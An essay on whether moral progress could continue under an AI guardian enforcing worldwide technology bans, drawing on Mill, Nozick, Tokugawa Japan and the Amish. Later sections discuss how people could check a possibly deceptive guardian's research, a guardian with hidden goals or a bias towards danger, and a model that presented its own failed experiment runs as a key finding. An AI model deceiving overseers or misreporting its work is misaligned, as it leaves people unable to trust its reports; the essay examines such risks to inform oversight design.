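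The theory also predicts that people can lose these gains if harsh conditions return, or if people wrongly believe that they have returned, especially when someone powerful benefits from spreading that belief.

Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Across a range of societies, people who were more used to markets made fairer offers. Buchanan and Powell also cite studies that link xenophobia to infectious disease and economic downturns. But places with more disease are usually also poorer and worse governed, so comparisons between countries can't easily show that disease causes xenophobia.

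The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. In 1658, during a war with Sweden, the Polish parliament ordered a Protestant sect accused of helping the invaders to convert or leave. The British antislavery campaign stalled in the 1790s, when the French Revolution frightened conservatives. But in 1806, during the war with Napoleon, abolitionists won a partial ban on the slave trade by presenting it as a way to hurt France and its allies, and Parliament abolished the trade the next year. American hostility to homosexuality grew as AIDS spread in the 1980s, but it was falling by the early 1990s, before effective drugs arrived. A threat seems to harm outsiders most when people blame them for it, and campaigners can sometimes change whom people blame.

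Brown rejects the idea that wealth makes people kinder, and points out that the richest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery. Buchanan and Powell can reply that wealth and security are necessary but not sufficient. This fits the history, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because any rich and cruel society could be missing some other condition.

### A guardian that protects people and one that frightens them

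Friedman thinks tolerance depends on rising incomes, but in Buchanan and Powell's theory it depends only on security, which a guardian might be good at providing. If the guardian prevented engineered plagues and nuclear attacks, people would have less reason to fear foreigners. The benefits might take a generation to appear, because in this theory signs of danger affect people most while they are growing up.

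But people respond to the danger they perceive. Suppose the guardian publicises every plot it stops, holds regular evacuation drills and reminds people daily that one foreign laboratory could kill them all. People might be safer than anyone in history and still feel surrounded by enemies. A ban on mirror bacteria could easily have this effect, because the threat involves both disease and suspicious strangers. *Précis* (Buchanan, 2020) describes how tribal thinking turns political disputes into supreme emergencies in which ordinary moral limits no longer apply. Anyone who proposed relaxing the ban might then look like a traitor.

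The people who control the guardian would have a motive to encourage this fear, because it would help justify their power. Keeping the danger secret would be a poor solution, because people can't judge a ban without knowing what it is for. Those in control could instead make the evidence available to anyone who wanted it and describe the danger as a possible accident, without blaming a country or group. Smallpox shows that this is possible. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the official stocks of the virus, and most people hardly ever think about it.

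### Existing technology and new technology

Abolitionists could not have collected 1.5 million signatures without printing, roads and a public that could read, so moral progress on that scale may well need a certain level of wealth and communication. The history of abolition gives much less support to the claim that moral progress needs a steady supply of new inventions.

A ban on new technology would leave people with what they already have. The average person today is several times richer than the average Briton was in 1833, and most adults in the world can read. If Britons had enough wealth and literacy for a mass movement then, people would still have enough under a guardian that stopped all further invention. It would be more dangerous to take away existing tools, such as ordinary computers, or to watch people so closely that they were afraid to use them to organise.

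The best argument that new technology still matters for moral change is Figueroa and Fouka's finding that industry gave influence to people with different values. If technology stood still, the same families and companies might stay in charge for longer. Elections, migration and revolts can also bring new people to power. But Britain's electoral reform of 1832, which made Parliament more willing to abolish slavery, owed a lot to the growth of industrial towns.

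New technology may also matter more when moral change requires ordinary people to give something up. Brown thinks most Britons gave up almost nothing by signing a petition against slavery, because the slaves were overseas and belonged to someone else. Ending factory farming would change what billions of people eat. Some would accept that for moral reasons, as the Britons who boycotted slave-grown sugar did, but many more might accept it if they could buy cell-grown meat that tasted the same and cost less. A broad ban on biotechnology might prevent people from developing such meat, though a ban on mirror bacteria would not.

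## Social experiments under worldwide limits

People often can't tell whether a new way of living would be better until somebody has tried it. A ban that prevents such trials could take away much of the evidence for moral arguments, even if everyone remained free to argue.

### Learning by living differently

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that most of what people believe is only half true, so a society needs "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions. Custom is evidence of what earlier people learned, but their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misunderstood it, and someone has to live differently to find out. Mill defended these experiments only where people take the risk themselves. A ban on mirror bacteria is consistent with that, since an escaped organism would endanger everyone.

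Mill expected few social experiments to improve on existing practice. He also thought most people could not see the use of an original idea in advance, because if they could, it would not be original. An official who approved only experiments that looked promising would therefore probably reject some of the most useful ones.

Mill thought Europe had kept improving because its nations and classes took many different paths. Each wanted to force the others onto its own path, but none succeeded for long. He believed China had made its people so alike that it had stopped improving and would need foreigners to start it again. He was wrong that China had stood still for thousands of years, but his remark is worrying for a world with a single set of rules, because there would be no outsiders to restart improvement. Constant change would not help if everyone changed together, as with fashions in clothing.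 Mill thought people usually notice the faults of their own way of life by seeing a different one.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick turned a similar idea into a plan for a whole society. People could join any community that would admit them and leave when they liked. A community could share all its property or restrict what its members read, as long as nobody had to live there.

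Nozick compares two ways of finding a good society. People could design one by working out what would be best and then building it, or they could use a filter, starting with many different communities and abandoning or changing those that turn out badly. He asks readers to imagine cavemen designing the best society for all time, and to consider whether we are any better placed to do so. A filter requires less knowledge than design, because people can recognise a bad society without being able to describe a perfect one.

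He insists that people must try the ideas, not just simulate them on a computer. They can also return to a rejected idea when conditions change, which biological evolution can't easily do. An indefinite ban fits this scheme only if people can lift it in practice.

Someone would have to protect the right to leave. Nozick admits that some communities might hide the alternatives from their members, and that moving is hard for someone who has spent decades in one place. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports an objection from the philosopher Chandran Kukathas, who thinks a state is badly suited to the job. For example, it would have to collect taxes, which might ruin communities that produce little more than they need. A guardian that supervised how every community treats its members might need less money, but it would have far more power than one that only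 looks for mirror cells.

### Whether migration shows which society is better

MacAskill wants people to try many kinds of society and move fairly freely between them. In *What We Owe the Future*, he suggests charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws. In a passage quoted in Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022), he imagines Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist charter cities, so that people could learn from experience which worked best. His example of a successful trial is Shenzhen, where China allowed freer markets from 1979 and average income grew 200-fold in forty years.

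The Quillette review objects that a city full of people is not a laboratory, and that few would vote to live in an anarchist experiment. It argues that political scientists can learn by comparing existing societies, and that Marxism has already failed often enough. It also points out that Shenzhen's reforms had already worked in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But this last point partly supports MacAskill, because those examples existed only because China's neighbours had organised their economies differently instead of the whole region following one plan.

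People may praise a society without wanting to live in it, so their willingness to move there is better evidence than what they say. One critic of the long reflection accepts this but points out that people may also move to a society that lives off others. Suppose a society of a million adults has no children. People arrive at 20 and die at 80, so it needs about 16,700 newcomers a year to stay the same size. Thousands of people would choose it every year and nobody would leave, but if everyone in the world lived that way, humanity would die out in about 80 years. The same problem arises if a society is pleasant because it extorts money from its neighbours. Researchers could allow for these effects if they knew about them, so migration is still useful evidence, but a simple count of arrivals could be badly misleading.

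The critic's other objection concerns population limits. MacAskill suggests that international rules might have to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. But once the most attractive country reached its limit, nobody else could move there, and people might rush to get in before then. The critic thinks the United States and its allies may already be so powerful that they would have to stop immigration at once.

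MacAskill compares the limits to antitrust law. But as the critic points out, that law forbids certain unfair ways of becoming a monopoly, not being one. By the same reasoning, the rules should forbid conquest but let countries grow by attracting people.

A guardian that prevented wars of conquest would make population limits less necessary. But Hanson warns in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that any central power strong enough to limit competition between societies could itself freeze their values. This is a good reason to give a guardian authority over a few technologies but not over how countries compete.

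Even completely free migration would leave some moral mistakes undetected, because people move for their own benefit. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and many came for the wages, so their presence doesn't show that the country treats workers justly. Farm animals and future generations can't move. Migration can reveal that a society is poor or frightening to live in, but it is much less likely to reveal that comfortable people are harming someone else.

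Besides providing evidence, variety may help create what people value. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that it does, because people develop by meeting different kinds of people and facing unfamiliar challenges. If so, people in a uniform world might never develop some of the values they would have wanted to compare.

### What bans leave open and what they close

Many experiments in living need no new technology. Even under bans much broader than one on mirror bacteria, people could still change their laws, families, property, religions and schools. On Israeli kibbutzim, communities that traditionally shared their property, children slept for decades in communal houses instead of with their parents. Many who grew up this way wanted something different for their own children, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had abandoned the practice. In 2001 the Netherlands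 became the first country to let same-sex couples marry, and more than thirty countries have since done the same. People elsewhere could check whether the harm opponents predicted was happening.

Many social ideas remain almost untried. A country could choose its legislators by lottery, abolish inheritance or give children the vote, and an AI guardian looking for dangerous technology would have no reason to interfere.

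But bans with a wider scope would prevent some ways of life altogether.

| Way of life | What people might learn from it | Ban that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Living alongside new kinds of artificial mind | How to treat minds very unlike our own | Limit on more capable AI |
| Living for 200 years | How long a marriage, a career or a prison sentence should last | Broad ban on biotechnology |
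| Living with an altered body or new senses | Which human needs depend on the human body | Ban on human genetic engineering |
| Living permanently beyond Earth | How to govern people who can't easily leave | Ban on space settlement |

Nozick thinks, as he explains in a footnote, that biologists wrongly assume somebody must decide what kinds of people there should be. They could instead run a "genetic supermarket" where parents choose their own children's traits, within moral limits, so that no central authority fixes the future of the species. A worldwide ban on genetic engineering would also be a central decision, in favour of the bodies people have now.

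But there are stronger reasons to restrict this experiment than an unusual town, because a person can't leave an altered body the way they can leave a town, and an engineered child never agreed to take part. Mill's defence of experiments covers only people who take the risk themselves, so it doesn't extend to such a child.

### Judging lives that nobody has lived

A ban on long lives or altered bodies would matter less if people could judge such lives and bodies without trying them. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill wrote that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. By that standard, nobody alive can say whether a life of 200 years is better than one of 80. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a first child, can change people's preferences so much that they can't properly assess the experience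 beforehand.

People seem to misjudge unfamiliar lives. Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life, although outsiders tend to expect such lives to be miserable. Most British abolitionists had never been slaves but could read accounts by people who had, whereas nobody could read such an account of life at age 180.

Part of the answer may come from lives that people already lead. Couples who have been married for sixty years know something about very long marriages, and deaf people who receive a hearing implant know what it is like to gain a sense. In an interview quoted by MichaelA, MacAskill suggests that AI systems could create new moral experiences for people to learn from. A person might try an extra sense in virtual reality for an afternoon. But a simulation of living for 200 years would have to last 200 years or leave most of it out, and a convincing simulation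 of a banned artificial mind might itself be the banned mind.

Even people who have lived a certain way can be unreliable judges of it. Nozick notes that someone who could create a world by imagining it might fill it with slaves who wanted nothing more than to live there. They would never leave, but their staying would not show that the world was good, so he excludes such worlds from his model. The same problem would arise with artificial minds designed to enjoy serving people.

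People can probably judge small changes to human life fairly well in advance, but large ones badly. A broad ban would therefore hinder moral learning most about the ways of life least like ours. That is a real loss, but some of those ways of life may also be the hardest to reverse if they go wrong.

### Tokugawa Japan

No society has lived under worldwide technology limits, but some have limited their own technology for many generations. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed Japan from 1603 to 1868, restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries. Vaporis (2012) translates their main orders in *Regulating Foreign Relations*. In 1635 the government forbade Japanese people to leave the country and ordered the execution of anyone who returned after living abroad. In 1639 it banned Portuguese ships because it saw Catholic missionaries and their supporters as a political threat.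 It had already outlawed ships that could carry more than 500 koku (roughly 75 tonnes) of rice, which ruled out ocean-going vessels.

These rules did not seal Japan off. Vaporis points out that trade with China and Korea grew after the Portuguese left. Dutch merchants could also stay, though from 1641 they had to live on Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour.

The early shoguns adopted the restrictions for particular political reasons and had not meant to isolate Japan, but people gradually came to see isolation as the ideal. When Western governments asked for changes in the nineteenth century, officials called the restrictions "ancestral law". Hanson fears this kind of habit. The government abandoned the restrictions only when the United States forced it to sign a treaty in 1854.

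The familiar story that Japan also gave up guns is mostly wrong. It comes largely from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. He argued that the Japanese had almost entirely abandoned firearms after 1637 and returned to the sword. He concluded that this proved people can control technology, and that an economy without growth can support a prosperous and civilised life. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, questioned both conclusions because Japan was then a peaceful feudal society that had closed itself off.

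Japanese historians reject the story itself. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence. Peasants in part of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. In the villages of one mountain area, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. The villagers used the guns to hunt and to keep boar, deer and other animals away from their crops.

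Japan's shogunate tightly restricted who could make and own guns, though gunsmiths continued to supply the shogunate itself, according to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's tourism ministry. The weapons changed little, and most were still matchlocks, which fire using a burning cord, when American warships arrived in 1853. Two centuries of peace probably explain this at least as well as the restrictions do, because nobody urgently needed a better gun. Japan is therefore poor evidence that a society can give up a useful technology, but it does suggest that a technology can stop improving when people have little reason to improve it.

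Other kinds of work continued. By 1683 the mathematician Seki Takakazu was using determinants, which help solve systems of equations, about ten years before Leibniz described them in Europe. Seki also found an important sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers. His account was published in 1712, after his death, and Jacob Bernoulli's in 1713. Seki had no contact with either man, but he had learned from Chinese algebra books that reached Japan. His successors made further discoveries, but they rarely connected mathematics with physics as Newton had.

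In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a tumour from a woman's breast under general anaesthesia, some forty years before American doctors made ether famous. Hanaoka, who had studied both traditional and Dutch-style medicine, had spent about twenty years developing the anaesthetic, a drink made from poisonous plants. His wife is said to have gone blind after he tested it on her. He made his pupils keep the recipe secret. Surgeons elsewhere didn't know about his work, so they kept operating on conscious patients.

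Japanese doctors also learned directly from Dutch books. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the restrictions on foreign books that did not promote Christianity. Half a century later, the physician Sugita Genpaku and several colleagues took a Dutch anatomy text to the dissection of an executed criminal. The organs matched the Dutch pictures and not those in the Chinese-style texts they had studied. It took both the foreign book and the dissection to persuade these doctors that the anatomy people had taught for centuries was wrong. They published a Japanese translation of the Dutch text in 1774.

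Limited contact also delayed the spread of useful knowledge. Edward Jenner published his smallpox vaccination method in 1798, but working vaccine did not reach Japan until 1849. Earlier samples had failed, partly because they did not survive the long voyage.

Tokugawa Japan's record on moral and political criticism is worse. In the 1750s the physician Andō Shōeki condemned class hierarchy and argued that men and women were equal, but hardly anyone read his main manuscript before a scholar found it in 1899. In 1839 the government arrested several students of Western learning who had criticised its treatment of foreign ships, and gave one of them, Takano Chōei, a life sentence. Officials accepted foreign anatomy but punished people who used what they had learned about the world to question the limits on foreign contact.

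Tokugawa Japan shows that people can do original science for generations under severe restrictions. But these were mainly restrictions on contact with other countries, and much of the best work drew on Chinese or Dutch knowledge from places without them. A worldwide ban would leave no such places. Japan was worse off in another way, because its population of about 30 million was mostly cut off from everyone else, while a worldwide ban on one technology would leave more than eight billion people free to share ideas about everything else.

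### The Amish

The Old Order Amish, a Christian group of more than 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, offer a better example of how to revise limits. They accept some modern technology, and for each new device they ask whether it would weaken their families and their church.

Each congregation, usually a few dozen families, has its own mostly unwritten rules. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised men and women meet and say whether they still agree with them. If they disagree badly enough, they can postpone communion until they settle the argument. Reviewing the rules regularly without setting an expiry date avoids the main fault of Goertzel's plan, which is that his AI nanny's rule would end after 200 years whether or not the danger had passed.

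The Amish have narrowed some bans on technology to the uses that worried them. Around 1910, Amish congregations in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from homes, partly because people were using them to gossip. Members still needed to call doctors and business customers, so congregations later allowed several families to share a telephone in a small outdoor hut. People could then make necessary calls but still had to visit their neighbours to chat. Similarly, most Amish are forbidden to own cars but allowed to pay someone to drive them.

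Amish congregations sometimes allow trials of new technology. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly described how an enthusiast might ask the bishop for permission to try a device. The neighbours then watch how it affects his family and work, and he has to be ready to give it up if they don't like what they see. Neighbouring congregations often reach different decisions, so each can learn from the others. When people can't agree, they sometimes separate. In 1966 about a hundred families in Lancaster County left for more permissive congregations.

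These methods work because the mistakes are small and easy to reverse. For example, a congregation that regrets allowing telephones can remove them. Nobody could recall a mirror bacterium that escaped, so a trial of one would need an extraordinarily secure laboratory, if anyone allowed it at all.

The Amish also depend on an outside world that keeps inventing things. They buy diesel engines and solar panels, use modern hospitals, and in some places plant genetically modified maize. They could see how cars and smartphones affected other people before deciding whether to allow them. They do almost no scientific research, and their children normally leave school at about 14. Their example therefore doesn't show whether science would continue if everyone lived under limits.

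The number of people who stay is also hard to interpret. Roughly 85 per cent of young people join the church when they are old enough for baptism, which may reflect the difficulty of leaving as well as approval. Those who leave have little formal schooling to help them find work, and relatives may shun those who leave after baptism. Nozick's worries about the difficulty of leaving apply here, as they would to any attempt to judge a community by how many people remain in it.

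The Amish have changed many rules about machines, but when they review a device, they mostly consider whether it fits the values they already have and seldom whether those values are right. For example, they have always allowed only men to be ministers. People voting regularly on a guardian's ban could do the same, carefully checking whether a technology was still dangerous but never reconsidering how much safety was worth.

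If a technology's harm would stay in one place, a guardian could still copy part of the Amish system by letting one region try the technology while the others waited. The other regions could then compare themselves with the one that tried it. For mirror bacteria and other dangers that could spread everywhere, the guardian would have to enforce the same ban worldwide, and people would have to find evidence some other way.

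## Whether the guardian AI could do the research itself

If a trial is too dangerous for people to run, they could ask the guardian to run it. The guardian could study mirror bacteria in a sealed laboratory that no human may enter, or supervise other AI systems doing so, and then publish its findings without explaining how to make the bacteria. A biologist who asks in a hundred years whether the ban is still right would have an answer.

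Unlike humans doing proxy research, the guardian could test the banned technology itself. But mirror bacteria would then exist in a building controlled by the world's most powerful AI system, and they might leak. A more cautious guardian would stick to proxy research and face the same limits as humans.

### What AI can already do

AI can do original mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

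The work is also cheap. In October OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of each result at $100 to $1,000.

AI does worse at ordinary research. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

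*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer ones, met the staff standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

These tasks came from a single employer, and models are improving fast. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it. A guardian able to police the world would presumably be a much better researcher than any of these systems. The harder problem is how people would know whether to believe its findings.

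### Why a proof is easier to trust than an experiment

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, and no human could read it all. He wrote it with Claude in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof.
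2. The code compiled without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same file.
3. The theorem that the code proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof was valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these programs checked the whole proof in less than half an hour. None of the checks relies on Claude being honest, so the same 17 million lines would still prove the Riemann hypothesis if a deceptive system had written them.

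People still have to check that the computer has proved what they wanted to know. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero. He also notes that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a careless reader could easily have assumed so.

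Checking also takes equipment. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. If a ban limited large computers, people might have to use the guardian's computer to check its work.

Experimental science has no equivalent of Lean. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that people can verify a proposed mathematical solution at negligible cost, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. According to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. Anthropic had 211 of them tested in a laboratory, which found that 17 bound to their targets as well as intended.

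Robots can do some of this testing. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run day and night. But however fast the experiments run, people would still have to trust the guardian's reports. If the guardian reports that mirror bacteria die within a week in ordinary soil, people could confirm this only by putting mirror bacteria in soil themselves, which the ban forbids.

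### Checking a finding without learning the secret

Cryptographers have a partial answer called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear disarmament, where inspectors need to know that a warhead is real but must not learn its design.

The warhead's owner secretly loads each detector in a set with a starting count, then fires neutrons through the warhead at the detectors. The starting counts are chosen so that a real warhead brings every detector to the same total, which produces a blank image, while a fake leaves marks. To stop the owner from choosing counts that suit a fake, the inspector also tests a warhead already known to be real, and decides at random which set of detectors to use for each warhead. An owner who cheats has about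 a 50 per cent chance of getting through one round, and less than a one in 1,000 chance of getting through ten.

This works because the inspector only needs to know whether two objects match. Similar methods could show that the guardian had run a particular simulation correctly, without revealing the details, but not that the simulation described real soil correctly. The designers of Castle Bravo made a mistake of that kind.

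People could also check the harmless parts of a finding. Suppose the guardian's finding rests on 1,000 claims, most of them about permitted things such as how immune cells react to mirror proteins. If 5 per cent of the claims were false and people repeated 60 experiments chosen at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. But a deceptive guardian could tell the truth about every claim people could test and lie only about the rest.

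A third possibility is to let a few trusted scientists see everything. They could judge the dangerous claims, but they would also learn the dangerous method, and everyone else would have to trust them as well as the guardian. Adding more scientists would make it less likely that they all made the same mistake, but more likely that one of them leaked the method.

### An enforcer that controls the evidence

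A guardian that did the research would control both the ban and most of the evidence about whether to keep it. American drug enforcement shows how this can go wrong. From 1968 until 2021, nearly all the cannabis legally available to American scientists for research came from one farm at the University of Mississippi. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which enforced the ban on cannabis, also decided whether anyone else could grow it for research. In 2007 one of its own judges recommended licensing a second grower, and the agency refused. Even honest officials could have refused, because they were responsible for stopping drug use and nobody would have blamed them for a study that never happened.

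A guardian might be biased in a similar way because its designers trained it mainly to prevent disasters. Suppose people think there is a 50 per cent chance that mirror bacteria are still dangerous. They also think there is a 20 per cent chance that the guardian would report danger whatever it found, and that otherwise it would report the truth. If it reports danger, they should raise their estimate that the bacteria are dangerous to about 83 per cent. Getting the same report every year for a century shouldn't raise the estimate further, because a biased guardian would send all those reports too.

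If the guardian AI reported that the ban on mirror bacteria was unnecessary, its report would be more convincing than one supporting the ban, because a guardian biased towards keeping the ban would not report that. But a guardian with the hidden goal of getting mirror bacteria released would also report that the ban was unnecessary.

The obvious remedy is to separate enforcement from research. In 1974 the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Similarly, one AI system could enforce the ban while others, built by different people, studied the danger and earned credit for finding mistakes in the enforcer's case. But the systems might all make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar data by similar methods. The enforcer could also still obstruct the research, because the other systems would need its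 permission to work with banned material.

Outsiders already find it hard to reconstruct what an AI company's systems have done. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes Anthropic's announcement that about 950 Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system. CNN then reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research in Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations. Studying the enzymes can't show how the agents found them, and Anthropic holds most of the records that might.

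### If people stop doing science

Hong and colleagues recognised GPT-6 Astra's key finding as a mistake because they run similar experiments themselves. People whose society had left research to the guardian for three generations might miss such a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that skills fade this quickly, or even faster. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. When the doctors worked without AI, they found such a growth in 28 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. Other changes in those months may have contributed to the fall, but the doctors were experienced and had used AI only briefly.

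Even a correct answer is less useful to people who don't understand it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted just after the certification that nobody had yet understood Alpöge's proof. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared a few days later, which gives mathematicians a better chance of understanding it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the new ideas in OpenAI's papers if they understood them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as well. For a ban, knowing why something is safe or dangerous is more useful than knowing only that it is. If people know that mirror bacteria are safe only because they starve without a certain nutrient, they can ask what would happen if a factory began to produce it.

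A narrow ban would not by itself cause this loss of skill, because immunologists and soil scientists could continue their own research and would be well placed to question the guardian's. The danger comes from letting AI do all the research because it is cheaper, which could happen without any ban.

### Asking the guardian what is right

If the guardian reported that lifting a ban would save 100,000 lives a year at a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, people would still have to decide whether to lift it, though they could also ask the guardian whether they should.

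The philosopher David Enoch gives the best argument for deferring to the guardian on moral questions in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). When a decision might wrong other people, and someone else is more likely to make it correctly, insisting on your own judgement exposes those people to extra risk. A patient could reasonably object to dying because voters wanted to work out the ethics for themselves. The guardian might also be more impartial than the voters, since it would neither need treatment nor profit from selling drugs.

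But Enoch's argument applies only if people have reason to think the guardian is the better judge. Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), contrasts moral experts with weather forecasters, whose record anyone can check against the weather. There is no similar way to check a moral expert. People could train an AI only on texts written before 1700 and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. If it did, that would be impressive, but it would show only that the AI could reach views we already hold, and people would be consulting the guardian to find out where those views are mistaken.

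An AI's ability to persuade people on moral questions is weaker evidence of good judgment than a track record would be. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025), Americans read answers to 50 dilemmas from the *New York Times* ethics column. They rated GPT-4o's answers as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. But *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. People tended to follow whichever advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most thought they would have given the same answer without it.

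In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that the models they tested favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, and that most of them also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. A guardian with that second bias might answer "no" to both "Should we lift the ban?" and "Should we keep the ban?" Newer models may not have these biases, but people could detect the bias towards "no" only by comparing answers to two versions of the same question, and that method can't detect a moral error that is consistent across both versions.

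The enforcer would be an especially bad choice of adviser. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could look for signs that its AI systems had begun to doubt its original principles, and modify the systems that showed them. Designers who kept an enforcer loyal to its stored values in this way would remove the doubts that moral inquiry depends on.

Even a separate and excellent adviser could make moral thought more uniform. A contributor to the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* attributes much of past moral progress to people with different blind spots pointing out one another's errors. They worry that if AI did much of society's thinking, a few very prolific systems that tend to give the same answers would dominate. If eight billion people consulted one guardian, they would all pick up the same blind spots from it.

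### Whether borrowed morals are progress

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but says that she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why and to judge similar cases. Eleanor couldn't work out whether eating an oyster is wrong too. Similarly, voters who kept the ban on mirror bacteria only because the guardian advised it couldn't work out whether to ban a mirror ribosome.

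A society that gave up a cruel practice only because the guardian advised it to would have made moral progress in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. But the guardian could also give people arguments and leave them to decide, as the abolitionists did with their pamphlets. If people followed the argument, tested it against their own experience and accepted it, the change would be theirs, even if the guardian proposed it first. In practice the two cases would be hard to tell apart, because a system that could predict which argument would persuade each person could make almost anyone feel that they had decided freely.

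When people change their minds by reasoning with an AI, the change can last for at least a while. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. The chatbot responded to each person's own reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This is only weak evidence about moral change over generations, because these were mainly beliefs about facts and two months is a short time.

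Rules can also last without agreement. Britain's Parliament stopped executions for murder in 1965, when most of the public wanted to keep them. Support for the death penalty in the British Social Attitudes survey did not fall below half until 2014, but Parliament never restored it. Voters could have elected politicians who promised to bring back hanging, so the survival of abolition shows that most of them at least tolerated it. Romania's abortion ban, by contrast, fell with the government that enforced it. If a guardian enforced a moral rule that nobody could repeal, the rule might last for centuries, but its survival would not show that most people tolerated it.
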